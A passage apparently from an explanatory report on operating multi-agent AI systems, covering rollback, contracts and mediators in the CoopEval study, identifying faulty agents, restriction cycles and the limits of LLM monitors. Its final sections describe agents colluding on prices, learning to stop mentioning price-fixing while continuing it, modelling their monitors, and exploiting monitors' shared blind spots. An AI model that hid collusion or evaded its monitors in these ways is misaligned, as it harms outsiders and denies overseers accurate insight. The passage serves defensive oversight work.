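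Rolling an agent back to an earlier version restores its weights but not its notes, the shared records or the other agents' memories. A partner that follows Grim will keep defecting even after the agent has gone back to cooperating, so the operator may also have to restore the notes on both sides. jedi.be's *trust accountability and ai coding swarms*, an engineer's blog post, argues for limiting damage and making rollback fast because nobody really knows how likely an agent is to fail.

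### Changing the rules or the partners

An operator can also make cooperation more rewarding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this with six models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent was told to maximize its own points. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after the replicator equation shifted the population towards the models with the highest payoffs.

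| Rule added to the game | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their play | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract moves payoffs from one player to another depending on what they do. In the queue game, suppose an agent that floods alone must give 2.5 points to the one that held back, leaving each with 2.5. If its partner holds back, an agent gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by flooding. If its partner floods, it gets 2.5 by holding back and 1 by flooding. Holding back is better in both cases, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

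A mediator chooses for the agents that delegate to it. It can promise to hold back if both agents delegate and to flood if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. In the experiment, the agents proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. Contracts and mediators both need someone to enforce the result, and contracts also need payoffs that agents can transfer.

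CoopEval's results are a reason not to reshuffle agents after every alarm. Repetition was far less effective at sustaining cooperation when partners changed, even when agents could see their new partners' records. Agents with new partners defected 80–100% of the time against those that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. If the alarm concerns a conflict, the operator should probably keep the partners together and add a contract. If it concerns collusion, breaking up the group may be the right response, because repeated contact also supports cooperation that harms outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues caution that their methods could be misused for collusion.

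Removing the agent that caused a failure requires identifying it first. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which automated methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. An operator who relied on methods with that accuracy would remove the wrong agent almost half the time.

Alarms may recur even after the agents causing the problem are removed. Magistrali and Shani replaced half of a group of monitors with agents that always dismissed alerts, and waited until at least 75% of the honest agents were dismissing alerts for three rounds in a row. They then removed the bad agents in four runs. Average behaviour returned towards its earlier level and every group dropped below the threshold, but all four later crossed it again. Their fitted model has only one resting point, which suggests that the later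 crossings were fluctuations rather than a second breakdown, but the fit is too uncertain to rule out other explanations.

### When the response starts a cycle

An operator who keeps imposing and lifting a restriction can create a cycle. Suppose agents defect 40% of the time without a rate limit and 10% of the time with one, and they adjust immediately when the limit changes. The operator imposes the limit when the cumulative-sum alarm goes off, after about 16 rounds. A second alarm, with the signs of the steps reversed, detects the return to 10% after about 22 rounds, and the operator lifts the limit. Defection rises again, and the sequence repeats about every 38 rounds, with an average defection rate of 23%.

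The agents' incentives without the limit never changed, so defection was bound to return when the operator lifted it. A waiting period between interventions would only lengthen the cycle. The operator could keep a milder limit permanently, or lift the limit for a few groups first and see whether they still cooperate. To test whether its responses are causing a cycle, the operator can wait a random number of extra rounds before it next lifts the limit. If defection then rises later by the same number of rounds, the responses are probably the cause.

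Agents may also react to a response before it happens. China introduced a rule in January 2016 that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in an index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that on January 7 the rule ended trading within half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that prices can become more volatile as they approach the trigger, which makes the halt more likely. Economists disagree about whether this effect occurred in China. The same could happen on a server that pauses at 95% load, because an agent that expects the pause has a reason to submit its jobs at 90%.

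### The limits of monitoring

Operators often use language models to read logs that are too long for people to read. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second that misses 10% independently reduces the share missed by both to 1%, but adding one that misses the same actions doesn't help. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated, so adding another copy of the same model may help very little. A monitor may also share a blind spot with the agents it watches if they run on the same model. Simple numerical alarms and human checks on a random sample of logs avoid some of these shared errors. Monitors can also influence one another, as the agents in Magistrali and Shani's experiment did, so it is safer for each monitor to judge a case before seeing the others' judgments.

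Monitoring can change what agents reveal. If developers penalize messages that mention price-fixing, agents may learn to stop fixing prices or only to stop mentioning it. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that detection becomes strategic when capable agents can model the agents that monitor them, as in the Hugging Face incident. Developers can keep some warning signs out of training, so that agents get no reward for hiding them. They can also check the results of agents' actions. *Colosseum* (2026) looks for collusion both in agents' conversations and in how far their actions favour a coalition over the whole group's objective.

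In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents. A company at least controls its own agents' records, but when agents from different companies deal with each other, each company may have a record of only its own side. An investigator could see in each of two sellers' logs that the agent keeps its price at 14, but would need both logs to tell whether the agents had agreed to do so. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account in the E-mini market because all trading took place on one exchange, which gave its records to a regulator. Even then, confidentiality rules limited them to publishing results for categories of traders. Agents that deal with each other across the open internet have no such exchange, so someone would first have to persuade or require the companies to share their records.
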